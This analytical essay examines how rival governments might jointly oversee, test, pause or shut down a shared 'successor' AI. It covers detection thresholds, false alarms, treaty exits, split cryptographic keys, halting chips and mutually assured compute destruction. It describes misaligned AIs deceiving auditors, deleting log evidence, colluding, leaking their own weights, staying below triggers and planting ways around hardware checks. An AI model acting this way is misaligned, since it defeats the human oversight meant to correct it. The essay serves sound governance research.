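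A settlement would end this kind of exchange, because no comparably capable independent AI would remain. If that cut the catch rate in the example from 80 to 40 per cent, the chance that the successor is misaligned would be 7 per cent instead of 2 after a clean result, and 47 per cent instead of 64 after an alarm. The parties could keep one capable model solely for testing, but its owner could also use it as a reserve. A tester built by the same methods as the successor might also have the same blind spots.

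### Proof, suspicion or failure to show safety

The parties would have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. If they demand proof of misalignment, they will probably never act in time, since audits often miss even the faults that researchers plant on purpose. They could instead act on strong suspicion. The most cautious rule would be to stop the successor unless its defenders could show that it was safe.

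The right level depends on what a mistake would cost. Let C be the loss from stopping a sound successor and S the average saving from stopping a misaligned one. Stopping is worthwhile once the probability of misalignment is above

C / (C + S)

In the earlier payoff model, a sound successor was worth 100, and life after a successful fallback was worth 60. Stopping a sound successor therefore loses 40 (C), assuming it does not resist. If the fallback works half the time, stopping a misaligned successor gains 30 on average (S), and the parties should stop the successor once the probability that it is misaligned passes 57 per cent. Only an alarm from the good test would justify stopping it, since that alarm raises the probability to 64 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the weak test. A fallback that works 90 per cent of the time lowers the threshold to 43 per cent, so parties with poor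 fallbacks would wait for more evidence.

If a brief pause loses the parties only 5 and protects them just as well, the limit falls to 14 per cent, and even the weak test's alarm would justify pausing. But a pause is useful only if it brings new evidence, because otherwise the parties will switch the successor back on knowing no more than before. They also could not pause at every alarm, because a weekly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would interrupt a sound successor two or three times a year, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

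Requiring a demonstration of safety works best before a system is in use. OpenAI now makes its most capable models pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely. Nothing depends on a model yet, so rejecting it causes little disruption. Once hospitals and armies rely on the successor, the same standard could require the parties to switch it off merely because their tests had become outdated. OpenAI expects tests to become outdated, since an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If switching off the successor would cause blackouts, a government would be tempted to lower the standard instead.

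### Who judges, and when

The engineers who built the successor would understand the evidence best, but they would also be judging their own work. Governments would be reluctant to lose a system they relied on, and each might suspect the other of falsely claiming misalignment to escape the settlement. Outside scientists would have less at stake but also less access. One workable arrangement would be for the engineers to run the tests while inspectors from each party see the raw records and decide separately whether the evidence meets the agreed standard. The inspectors could still explain away evidence that all of them had seen. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a similar way its own scheme could fail, in which officials approve weak safety arguments because they want their project to succeed.

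Setting a trigger in advance avoids some of the problems of deciding during a crisis. When the parties sign, neither knows which of them will depend more on the successor when an alarm is raised, so they can agree on a threshold without knowing whom it will hurt. In a crisis they would know, and the more dependent party would argue for waiting. They might also be relying on the successor's own advice about whether the alarm was real.

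OpenAI's rules, which tie security requirements to levels of dangerous capability, give a modest example of acting before there is proof. In August 2026 the company determined that its Astra models "may have" a critical level of cyber capability, and it kept a significant number of projects paused until they met the stricter standard. But the trigger was Astra's capability, which is easier to measure than its goals, and OpenAI could lift the pause on its own whenever it chose.

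A trigger written in advance may also miss a kind of failure that nobody foresaw, and a successor that knows the threshold can stay just below it. The parties could make such evasion harder by tying some triggers to their own ability to oversee the successor. For example, they could agree to pause it whenever inspectors lose access to its records or can no longer follow its reasoning, whatever its test scores. Such a trigger requires no judgement about the successor's goals. But it could force the parties to pause a system that is working well, and they would have to accept that possibility when they sign.

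## False claims of misalignment as a way out of the settlement

A party that regrets the settlement could use the alarm procedure to get out of it. It might regret the settlement because it gained less from the successor than it expected, or because it came to believe that it would win a new race to build national AI. The others would treat it as a defector if it just left, so it could first announce that the successor was misaligned and present its departure as a service to everyone.

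The other parties would find a false claim of misalignment hard to refute, since neither clean test results nor years of good behaviour can rule out a deceptive successor, and nobody could rely on the successor's own denial. The claim also sounds responsible, because the other parties share the fear behind it. A government that raised a false alarm could always say it was being careful, since ignoring a true warning might have meant losing everything.

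### What a claim is worth

In the earlier invented example, the test caught 80 per cent of misaligned systems and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound ones, so an alarm raised the probability of misalignment from 10 to 64 per cent. If the other parties know that a party reports its results honestly, its claim is as strong evidence as the alarm itself.

Now suppose that one party in five wants to leave and would make the claim whatever its tests showed. The others cannot tell which kind of party they are dealing with, so they have to reckon with both:

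P(claim if misaligned) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.84

P(claim if sound) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

P(misaligned after a claim) = (0.10 × 0.84) / (0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.24) = 0.28

Out of 1,000 such cases, the others would hear 84 true claims and 216 false ones, 180 from opportunists and 36 from honest parties with faulty results.

A probability of 28 per cent is above the earlier payoff model's 14 per cent threshold for a brief pause, but well below its 57 per cent threshold for stopping the successor. Even if only one party in 50 were an opportunist, a claim would raise the probability to 56 per cent, still slightly too low to justify stopping the successor.

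It also matters who makes the claim. A party whose hospitals and army depend heavily on the successor has little to gain from a false alarm, so its claim might raise the probability of misalignment to nearly the full 64 per cent. Two separate claims from parties of unknown honesty would raise it to 58 per cent, but only if their tests and motives were independent. Their motives might not be, because both parties could easily regret the settlement for the same reason.

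### A true warning that rivals do not believe

Parties that expect most warnings to be false may also dismiss true ones, such as the 84 true claims in the example. An honest party that foresees this may hesitate to warn them.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional case in which two American companies have leading AIs, OpenBrain's Agent-4, which is misaligned, and Elaris Labs' Elara-3, which is not. After someone leaks a memo about Agent-4's behaviour, the US president orders the two AIs to test each other. Over a week they run hundreds of tests, search each other's memories and look for internal signs of deception. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious actions. The human scientists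 find the results ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it will not run a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

The verdict against Agent-4 is correct, but by acting on it the United States loses its most capable AI and soon falls behind China for the first time. Even this loss does not convince most Chinese researchers that the warning was sincere. Washington publishes only a redacted report, and they interpret it with the help of their own leading AI, Deep-1, which is secretly working with Agent-4. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is better aligned than Deep-1. They suspect that the Americans condemned Agent-4 because it would not support their bid for dominance, an explanation that appeals to leaders who already believed the United States was seeking dominance.

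China freezes its stolen copies of Agent-4, partly because it fears sabotage and partly because Deep-1 is by then nearly as capable. China keeps the weights in case it changes its mind. Agent-4 later leaks its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen begin to use it.

The story is a guess about systems that do not exist, since it relies on AIs that can mislead experts in two countries. But it also shows more ordinary reasons a warning could fail. China could not see the full evidence, and it had an obvious reason to suspect the accuser of acting selfishly. Under a settlement, letting every party's inspectors see the raw records, as suggested earlier, would deal with the lack of evidence. The suspicion would remain as long as the accuser might benefit from leaving.

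### How states have left arms treaties

Several arms treaties let a member leave for reasons it judges for itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties lists conditions for ending the whole treaty, and they mainly set out how a single state may leave. The usual clause in arms control allows a state to withdraw when "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

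North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under this clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1993 but reversed its decision before the notice ran out. It again gave notice in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor compliance with the treaty. Many other members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite these objections.

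The United States used the same kind of clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. He did not have to show that Russia had broken the treaty or get an outside body to agree. A party to the settlement could use a similar clause by announcing that its own experts had lost confidence in the successor.

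The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is closer to a contested technical finding. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations in return. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspector could settle the argument. The United States left in August 2019. American officials had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Even when an accusation is true, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government acted because of the violation or because the accusation gave it a convenient way out.

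Accusations do not always lead to withdrawal. Finke notes that the United States and Russia have accused each other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but that no state has used the convention's exit clause. A state that suspects others of making such weapons gains little by leaving, since it can make them secretly while remaining a party. A party to the settlement would have more to gain, because leaving would free it to build a national AI openly.

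### What general treaty law allows

A settlement with no exit clause would fall back on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which gives states three main grounds for ending a treaty without the others' consent:

- **Breach (Article 60).** If one side of a two-party treaty violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may end or suspend the treaty. When there are more parties, the rest must agree unanimously to end it. A single party may suspend its own obligations if the breach especially affects it or radically changes everyone's position.
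- **Impossibility (Article 61).** A state may leave if something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed, unless its own breach was the cause.
- **Changed circumstances (Article 62).** A state may leave after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of its consent, and the change must radically transform what it still has to do.

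A misaligned successor would not fit these grounds well. Misalignment is not a breach by any party unless someone caused it on purpose, so a state relying on Article 60 would have a reason to accuse its rival of sabotage. Article 61 would probably not apply either, because the successor would still exist. A party would also struggle to call misalignment unforeseen under Article 62 if the settlement itself contained fallbacks for it. The parties would therefore have to write their own rules for disputed claims of misalignment.

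### Hungary and the joint dam

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute in which a state had left a joint river project, saying it was dangerous. The dispute has much of the structure of a false or premature alarm.

In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a single system of dams, canals and power stations on the Danube. The treaty had no exit clause. Hungary stopped work on the dam at Nagymaros in May 1989 and decided in October to abandon it. Hungary argued that the system would ruin wetlands and endanger the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Czechoslovakia replied that Hungary was exaggerating and that engineers could fix most of the problems.

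Czechoslovakia then prepared a substitute, Variant C, on its own territory and began building it in November 1991. On 19 May 1992, Hungary gave notice that it would end the treaty six days later. That October, Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal.

Hungary's main defence was necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation. The International Court of Justice applied five conditions. The state must be protecting an essential interest, against a grave and imminent peril, by the only means available. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other side, and it must not have helped to cause the emergency. A state that pleads necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met these conditions.

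The Court accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest but found that the peril was neither well enough established nor imminent. A distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive, but uncertainty alone is not enough. Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported that nobody could yet evaluate the effects and had asked for years of monitoring. Hungary could instead have added gravel to the riverbed or treated the river water, though treatment would have cost more. It had also helped to create the situation by agreeing in February 1989 to speed up the works, three months before it stopped them.

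The Court held that even a successful plea of necessity would only have left the treaty dormant, and that the duty to comply would have revived once the emergency was over. It also rejected Hungary's argument that joint operation had become impossible, because this was partly the result of Hungary not building its share. New environmental knowledge did not justify termination either, because the treaty already contained ways of adjusting to it. Finally, Hungary relied on Variant C as a breach too early. Preparing Variant C was lawful, and Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river, five months after Hungary's notice of termination.

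Both countries had therefore acted unlawfully, the treaty remained in force, and each owed the other compensation. They had to negotiate a way to run the system together. Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's side, asked for an additional judgment in 1998 and dropped the request only in 2017, according to the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017).

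This is only an analogy with AI, but it shows a problem with legal standards of proof. A party whose test had given a 64 per cent chance of misalignment would probably not meet the Court's requirement that the peril be certain and inevitable. Hungary could wait for better data because ecological damage to a river builds up slowly and can be observed, but a party facing a deceptive successor might not get better data until it was too late to act.

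The Court treated Hungary's concerns as real, so the case does not show that Hungary was lying. But the Court also noted that when Hungary asked for slower work in 1983, its reasons were mainly economic. A government can hold a sincere fear more firmly when it has other reasons to want out of a project. The rules of a settlement would have to deal with such mixed motives as well as with deliberate lies.

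### A neutral finding

The parties could send every claim to a panel that repeats the test and publishes its result. If the test is good, the panel is honest, and its errors are independent of the accuser's, its finding can largely settle whether the claim is true. The table continues the example with one opportunist in five.

| Probability of misalignment | Test catches 80% | Test catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
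| After a party's claim | 28% | 11% |
| After a claim and an alarm from the panel | 86% | 21% |
| After a claim and a clean result from the panel | 8% | 11% |

The panel exposes most false claims and upholds most true ones when it has the good test, but its neutrality adds very little when it has only the weak test, which a deceptive successor usually passes. The judges in the Danube case could leave the scientific dispute open because they found other reasons to decide against Hungary. A panel on misalignment would have to decide whether the successor was misaligned.

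Neutral members would also be hard to find. Experts from the rival powers would have a stake in the answer, and experts from smaller countries would still depend on the successor at home. As with the triggers, choosing the members in advance would help.

If a claim of misalignment is true, the main problem with investigating it is the delay. Eight years passed between Hungary's first suspension of work and the judgment. Even the week of tests in the AI Futures Project's scenario could be too long with a superintelligent successor, which would know that it was under investigation. The panel can protect the parties only if they pause the successor before the panel starts work.

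### Notice periods

A notice period forces a party to wait between announcing that it will leave and leaving. Finke recommends four months for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. He imagines NATO's members and China as signatories, with some states that could develop advanced AI staying outside. In the case he considers typical, one of those outsiders acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building data centres to house the chips. The signatories need to leave in time to stay ahead, so he bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken to build such a data centre, about four months. This is short compared with other agreements, at the 28th percentile of the 86 that an earlier study examined.

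Finke includes a right to leave because states may prefer to break an agreement that gives them no lawful way out. But he rates exit for extraordinary events poorly, because such events are hard to verify and may have little to do with whether the danger has passed. If no outside state could develop advanced AI, he would omit the right. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which had no exit for extraordinary events, and the disputes over the NPT and ABM withdrawals.

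His reasoning only partly applies to a settlement, because his signatories keep their own AI and the threat he worries about comes from outside the agreement. Under a settlement, the danger could come from the successor, and notice would instead give the remaining parties time to check the claim and prepare their own systems. Four months' notice would protect a party that could rebuild in three months but not one that needed a year. The parties could also suspend the right to leave while a panel investigated. Similarly, under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state cannot complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict that it is part of.

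If the successor really is misaligned, a long notice period keeps an honest party dependent on a dangerous system, and giving notice warns the successor as well as the other parties. A notice period for leaving the settlement is therefore tolerable only if the party can stop relying on the successor immediately.

### A price for leaving

Trade agreements often let a government suspend a promise if it pays for doing so. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that keep tariffs low but sometimes face strong pressure at home to raise them. Let B be what a government would gain by breaking the rules in the current period, k the price of using the escape clause, and K the price at which it would be indifferent between paying and abandoning the agreement for good. The government abandons the agreement if B and k are both above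 K. Otherwise, it keeps the rules while B is below k, and if B is higher, it pays k and returns to the rules afterwards.

With an invented value of K = 50 and a price of 20, a government that could gain 10 follows the rules, while one that could gain 70 pays to use the clause and later returns to the agreement. If the price were 2, governments would use the clause for almost any small advantage. If it were 60, the government that could gain 70 would break the agreement entirely instead of paying.

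The escape clause helps because the alternative is harsh. Without one, the governments in the model can deter cheating only by threatening never to cooperate again. This works if the weight δ that they give to the next period satisfies

δ > B_max / (P − N + B_max)

where B_max is the largest possible gain from cheating, P the average value of cooperating and N the value when both cheat. If B_max is 60 and P − N is 20, δ must be above 0.75. With a suitable price for escape, cooperation can survive at lower values too, though the price must fall as governments care less about the future. No outside power has to collect the payment. An institution only has to report whether the government paid, since the other side punishes it if it did not.

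Trade also offers some evidence that escape provisions are used less when using them is more burdensome. The main American escape clause carries an obligation to compensate trading partners. Petitioners brought 92 cases under it between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries received protection. Governments worldwide have used the less burdensome rules against dumping, or unfairly low-priced imports, more than 2,000 times since 1970. These figures cover different countries and periods, so they are only suggestive.

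In the model, a government escapes its obligations for a while and then needs its partners again. A party that left the settlement and built the only advanced AI might never need them again, in which case no later penalty would deter it. The parties would have to collect the penalty in advance, for example as a deposit that an accuser gets back if the panel confirms its claim.

Such a deposit separates honest parties from opportunists only as well as the test does. With the good test, an honest party that has seen an alarm would lose its deposit 47 per cent of the time, and an opportunist with no evidence would lose it 88 per cent of the time. If the deposit were 20, the honest party would lose about 9 on average and the opportunist about 18. With the weak test, both would lose the deposit about 94 per cent of the time. It would then discourage true and false warnings almost equally, and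 the parties most likely to stay silent would be those facing a deceptive successor. It would be safer to charge parties only for leaving the settlement, not for giving warnings.

### Stopping without restarting

A party might falsely claim that the successor is misaligned so that it can build a national AI. The settlement could therefore let a party call for the successor to stop, but keep the ban on national systems in force until the parties lifted it together. This would still protect honest parties from the successor, while a party that made a false claim would lose the successor's services and gain no lawful head start.

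The Danube judgment contains a rough model for this. Necessity could suspend Hungary's duty but not end the treaty, and Czechoslovakia could build its substitute but not operate it. Similarly, parties could prepare chips and staff during an investigation but not train or run a new system. But preparation shortens the time needed to rebuild, so an opportunist would end up closer to a national AI even if its claim failed.

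Some parties might also misuse a right that only let them stop the successor. If a pause reduced one party's payoff by 2 and that of a rival more dependent on the successor by 8, the first might call for pauses simply to weaken the second. The parties could limit how often each of them may call a pause, but a party that had used up its allowance could not act on a real alarm.

A real alarm would also make the ban dangerous. The parties would have no advanced AI while they faced states that never signed, or a successor that had copied itself to computers beyond their control. The ban would hold back honest parties more than one that was already cheating. The parties could agree to end the ban for everyone on the same day once the panel confirms the alarm, which would remove most of the head start. But the panel might be unable to meet in an emergency, or its results might be as ambiguous as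 those in the scenario. Without a deadline for the panel's decision, the parties could wait indefinitely. If the ban lapsed automatically at a deadline, an opportunist would know how long it had to keep the dispute going.

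## Joint authority to shut the successor down

To pause the successor, someone needs the right to order a pause and the equipment to enforce it. Each party could hold this power alone, or the parties could have to agree before using it. This choice affects how often they fail to stop a misaligned successor and how often they switch off an aligned one.

### Who may stop it

Suppose each party runs its own version of the good test from the earlier invented examples, which catches 80 per cent of misaligned systems and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound ones. Suppose also that the errors are independent and everyone acts honestly on the results.

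If either of two parties may stop the successor, a misaligned one survives only when both tests miss it, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2²). A sound one has to pass both tests, and its chance of doing so is 90.25 per cent (0.95²). If both parties must agree, they stop a misaligned successor with probability 0.8² and a sound one with probability 0.05². If two of three must agree, the chance of stopping a misaligned successor is

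3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896

The last column of the table assumes one test a month with independent results.

| Who must raise the alarm | Stops a misaligned successor | Stops a sound one | Stops a sound one at least once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party, testing alone | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| Either of two | 96% | 9.75% | 71% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 3% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 8% |

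The two-of-three rule catches slightly fewer misaligned systems than "either of two" and causes less than a tenth as many false stops. This advantage depends on the tests failing independently. If all the parties used the same method and always got the same result, every rule would stop 80 per cent of misaligned systems and 5 per cent of sound ones. Requiring agreement does the most damage when the successor is good at hiding its misalignment. If deception reduced each test's catch rate to 10 per cent, "either of two" would still stop the successor 19 per cent of the time, but "two of three" would stop it only 2.8 per cent of the time and "both of two" 1 per cent.

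With only two parties, the better rule depends on what a stop costs. In the earlier payoff model, stopping a sound successor lost 40 and stopping a misaligned one gained 30 on average. With a 10 per cent chance of misalignment, the expected loss from mistakes is

0.1 × (chance of a miss) × 30 + 0.9 × (chance of a false stop) × 40

The expected loss is 3.6 if either party can stop the successor alone and 1.2 if both must agree. For a brief pause, where the loss is 5 instead of 40, the expected losses are 0.6 and 1.1, so it is better to let either party act alone.

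If both parties have good tests and only one test raises an alarm, the probability of misalignment by Bayes' rule is 27 per cent, which is above the 14 per cent threshold for a pause but below the 57 per cent threshold for a full stop. If both tests raise an alarm, the probability is 97 per cent. The parties could therefore reasonably agree that either may pause the successor but that only both together may shut it down for good. With weak tests, even two alarms would raise the probability only to 31 per cent, so the parties would never reach the threshold for a full stop.

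### Threats and vetoes

Governments may not act honestly on their test results. Suppose, as in the example of a party that calls pauses to weaken its rival, that one party would lose 2 units from a stop and the other would lose 8. The less dependent party can then demand anything worth up to 8 units in return for leaving the successor on. It would lose 2 units by carrying out the threat, so its rival might not believe it. But great powers also care about their relative strength. If the less dependent party values each unit its rival loses at more than a quarter of a unit of its own, it gains from the stop, and the threat is credible. It would not have to threaten openly, since its experts could express doubts about the successor shortly before a trade negotiation.

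Requiring consent removes this threat but gives every party a veto. Parties can honestly disagree about when to stop the successor, because the threshold given earlier, C / (C + S), is higher for a party that depends more on it. Suppose each party would gain 30 (S) from stopping a misaligned successor. A party that would lose 20 (C) by stopping a sound one should act when the probability of misalignment is above 40 per cent, and a party that would lose 60 should act only above 67 per cent. A single alarm from the good test puts the probability at 64 per cent, so the more dependent government would refuse even if the two agreed on all the evidence. It could also demand something in return for its consent, even if it privately wanted to stop the successor.

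Under a two-of-three rule, no single party can shut the successor down or block a shutdown. But if the United States and China disagreed, the third party would decide, and both countries would seek its support. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of AI 2040 on the forum GreaterWrong, questions whether either country would let other nations break ties between them.

The parties also need a rule for restarting the successor after a pause. If either can pause it but both must agree to restart it, one party can make a pause permanent. If a pause ends after 14 days unless both extend it, one party can have a misaligned successor switched back on by refusing to extend. A neutral panel like the one described earlier could decide whether to extend the pause, provided it had a test that could give useful evidence of misalignment within 14 days.

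### Two keys

In 1958, Britain and the United States agreed to station 60 American Thor missiles in England, where they stayed until 1963. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, and the Americans kept custody of the nuclear warheads. The agreement made any launch a joint decision of the two governments. The equipment enforced this by giving each government a veto, because launching a missile required a British officer's key and arming its warhead required an American officer's key.

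The Thor system made launching hard, which suited a missile that was harmless on its pad. The successor would be running all the time, and the danger would come from letting it continue. To follow Thor's logic, the parties would need two keys to keep the successor running, so that either could stop it by withdrawing its key. If switching it off required both keys, one hesitant government could keep a dangerous system running.

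Something like this happened in Bosnia, where from 1993 NATO aircraft could strike only if both NATO and the United Nations approved. The UN had reason to hesitate, since Bosnian Serb forces had taken hundreds of its peacekeepers hostage after air strikes in May 1995. When those forces attacked the UN "safe area" of Srebrenica that July, UN commanders refused or delayed Dutch peacekeepers' requests for air support. NATO aircraft dropped two bombs on the day the town fell, and Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Afterwards, the UN transferred its authority to approve strikes from civilian officials to military commanders, and a NATO bombing campaign began at the end of August. Air support might not have saved the town, but requiring joint approval gave a veto to the organisation whose own people would suffer if it approved a strike. A government whose hospitals and power grid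 ran on the successor would be in a similar position.

Allies sometimes share authority over weapons without each holding a physical key. When American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common in 1983, Britain had no key to them and relied on an understanding that the two governments would decide jointly on their use. Rivals who had just given up their own AI would probably want equipment that would enforce such a promise.

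### Split keys and "continue" messages

The modern equivalent of Thor's keys is a cryptographic key split among several parties. *How to Share a Secret* (Adi Shamir, 1979) describes a way to do this. To require two of three parties, the secret is set as the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing because a line from any starting height can pass through it.

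Suppose the secret is 5 and the line is 5 + 3x, with each value replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The three parties receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. Together, the first and third parties can work out that the slope is 3 and the secret is 5. On its own, the first party knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets is still equally likely. To require more than two parties, Shamir uses a curve that takes more points to determine. Real keys use far larger numbers.

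The parties can split either the key that runs the successor or the key that stops it. If there are n parties and running it takes the shares of any k, then any n − k + 1 parties can stop it by withholding theirs. With three parties, if all three are needed to run it, any one can stop it, but if only two are needed, two must refuse. In MacAskill's plan for an international project, every founding leader has a kill switch, but unlocking the weights takes two thirds of the founders. If restarting the AI also required unlocking the weights, one leader could stop it quickly, but restarting it would take the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

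A split key protects weights only in storage. Once the parties have unlocked the weights and loaded them onto chips, withdrawing a share does not stop the running system. To retain control, they could use chips that halt unless they regularly receive a "continue" message. Each chip would generate a random number, and the parties would sign it with their private keys and send it back. The chip would check the signatures and then perform a fixed amount of further computation. Since the number changes every time, nobody could reuse an old message or collect a supply in advance. Because the limit is on computation rather than time, nobody could extend it by turning back a clock. If the chip needs both parties' signatures, either party can stop it by withholding its signature.

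With hourly messages, the successor can run for at most about an hour after a party withdraws its consent, but a damaged cable could shut down a hospital system the same afternoon. With weekly messages, most network failures wouldn't cause a shutdown, but the successor could keep running for up to a week after consent is withdrawn. The parties could set different intervals for different services, such as an hour for training new models and several days for hospitals.

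They would also have to trust the chips. In *AI 2027*, two misaligned AIs design the hardware for Consensus-1 as well as the model, and nothing would stop them from including a way around such a check. Human engineers would therefore have to design the halting circuit and keep it simple enough for inspectors from every party to examine. Even then, the human signers might approve each message out of habit or because the successor had persuaded them.

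### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is the most developed plan for making rivals' AI hardware stoppable. The United States and China would keep building data centres while slowing their progress towards superintelligence, so if the deal broke down, both would have far more compute for a race than they had at the start. The plan therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), which would let each side destroy the other's new compute if that happened.

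Under the arrangement described in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and their chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and their chips would need the same messages from the United States. If either side caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres. Chip factories and AI-run robots would also stay in special zones where the rival could destroy them, since a defector could otherwise use them to rebuild quickly.

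An owner could not realistically defend its data centres in these locations. If the deal collapsed, it would be expected to destroy them as it withdrew so that its rival could not seize them. Each country would still have a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", sized to match its compute before the deal. This is meant to return both sides to roughly where they started without a battle on either's home territory.

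Attacking data centres in a rival's own country would be far more dangerous. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on a paper by Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, about how the United States might respond if China were about to reach AGI first. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and says missiles and bombs carry the greatest risk of escalation. MACD is meant to make destruction less provocative by having the rivals agree to it beforehand and moving the targets abroad.

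Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but doubts that MACD would work. Detection might be too slow, because the extra compute would speed up an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI-driven improvements in AI. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take a couple of weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or less in 2040. If inspectors needed several days to notice, the defector could complete the explosion, or at least copy its weights and research elsewhere, before losing its data centres. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought proposes giving all AIs guardrails against such searches, but admits that people also have to study those weaknesses to fix them.

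Destruction might also be too slow, because a defector could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to hold the data centres for a few days. Banning the owner's military from the surrounding region would help. The arrangement would be more complicated with more than two powers. For example, if some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and some within America's, the United States could no longer stop Europe without China's help, and China and Europe could race together against the United States.

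Forethought is most worried that a government would choose not to carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace in nuclear deterrence, but under MACD it would let a defector escape punishment. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep everything and race. Destroying the data centres would also weaken China's relative position. By 2040, the plan gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent, but their shares of cold storage are 80 and 8 per cent. If both countries lost their data centres, China would go from having a little over half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

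The immediate costs would also be enormous, since by then the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater resistance to destroying an economy. As one remedy, it suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval.

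### No agreed way to settle a dispute

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each country could ruin the other but not how they would settle disagreements before doing so. In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe and American ones want a ban, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees. The critique points out that international agreements are usually meant to replace contests of strength with a procedure, such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes.

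According to the critique, governments would also worry that the threat could be used for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might trigger MACD because America would lose more. Chinese leaders, in turn, might fear that an unstable US president would trigger it for no good reason. Nuclear deterrence has a clear alarm because radar can detect missiles in flight. The critique compares the AI case to having a panel of quarrelling experts decide whether anyone has launched a missile.

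One of the plan's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that research transparency and MACD would still improve on the status quo, even if countries had to handle each dispute as it came. This defence is reasonable for a plan whose members keep their own AI, but under a settlement the parties would depend on a single system from the first day and would find it much harder to improvise a procedure after an alarm.

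### What changes when the compute runs a shared system

If the data centres run one successor for everybody, the fear of falling behind no longer deters a shutdown, because a party that stops the successor also takes it from its rival, and neither has a national AI to race with. But this holds only if the parties have roughly equal reserve compute. If one held ten times as much as the other, as in Plan A's cold storage, the weaker party might keep running a successor it suspects is misaligned rather than face its rival without it.

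Misalignment in the successor would be harder to detect than a violation of Plan A. Inspectors enforcing Plan A look for forbidden uses of compute, which leave physical traces. Under a settlement, the successor could use compute entirely legally and still have the wrong goals, so the decision to shut it down would rest on the kind of expert judgement that the critique compares unfavourably with radar.

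Deterrence is also less useful against a misaligned successor than against a government. A government may keep a deal because it fears losing its data centres, but a credible threat to shut the successor down if the parties discover its goals would give it more reason to hide them. The successor could also copy its weights before the parties acted, as Forethought fears a defector would, and a copy would then survive even if they destroyed every official data centre.

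The location of the chips could override the treaty's voting rule. Suppose the successor's chips are split evenly between two countries, and each government can cut the power only on its own territory. The treaty might let either government stop the successor, but a full shutdown would require both. A government that acted alone would lose services at home while its rival kept a working successor on the other half of the chips. For either government to be able to stop the successor alone, every chip in both countries would have to need messages from both governments to keep running.

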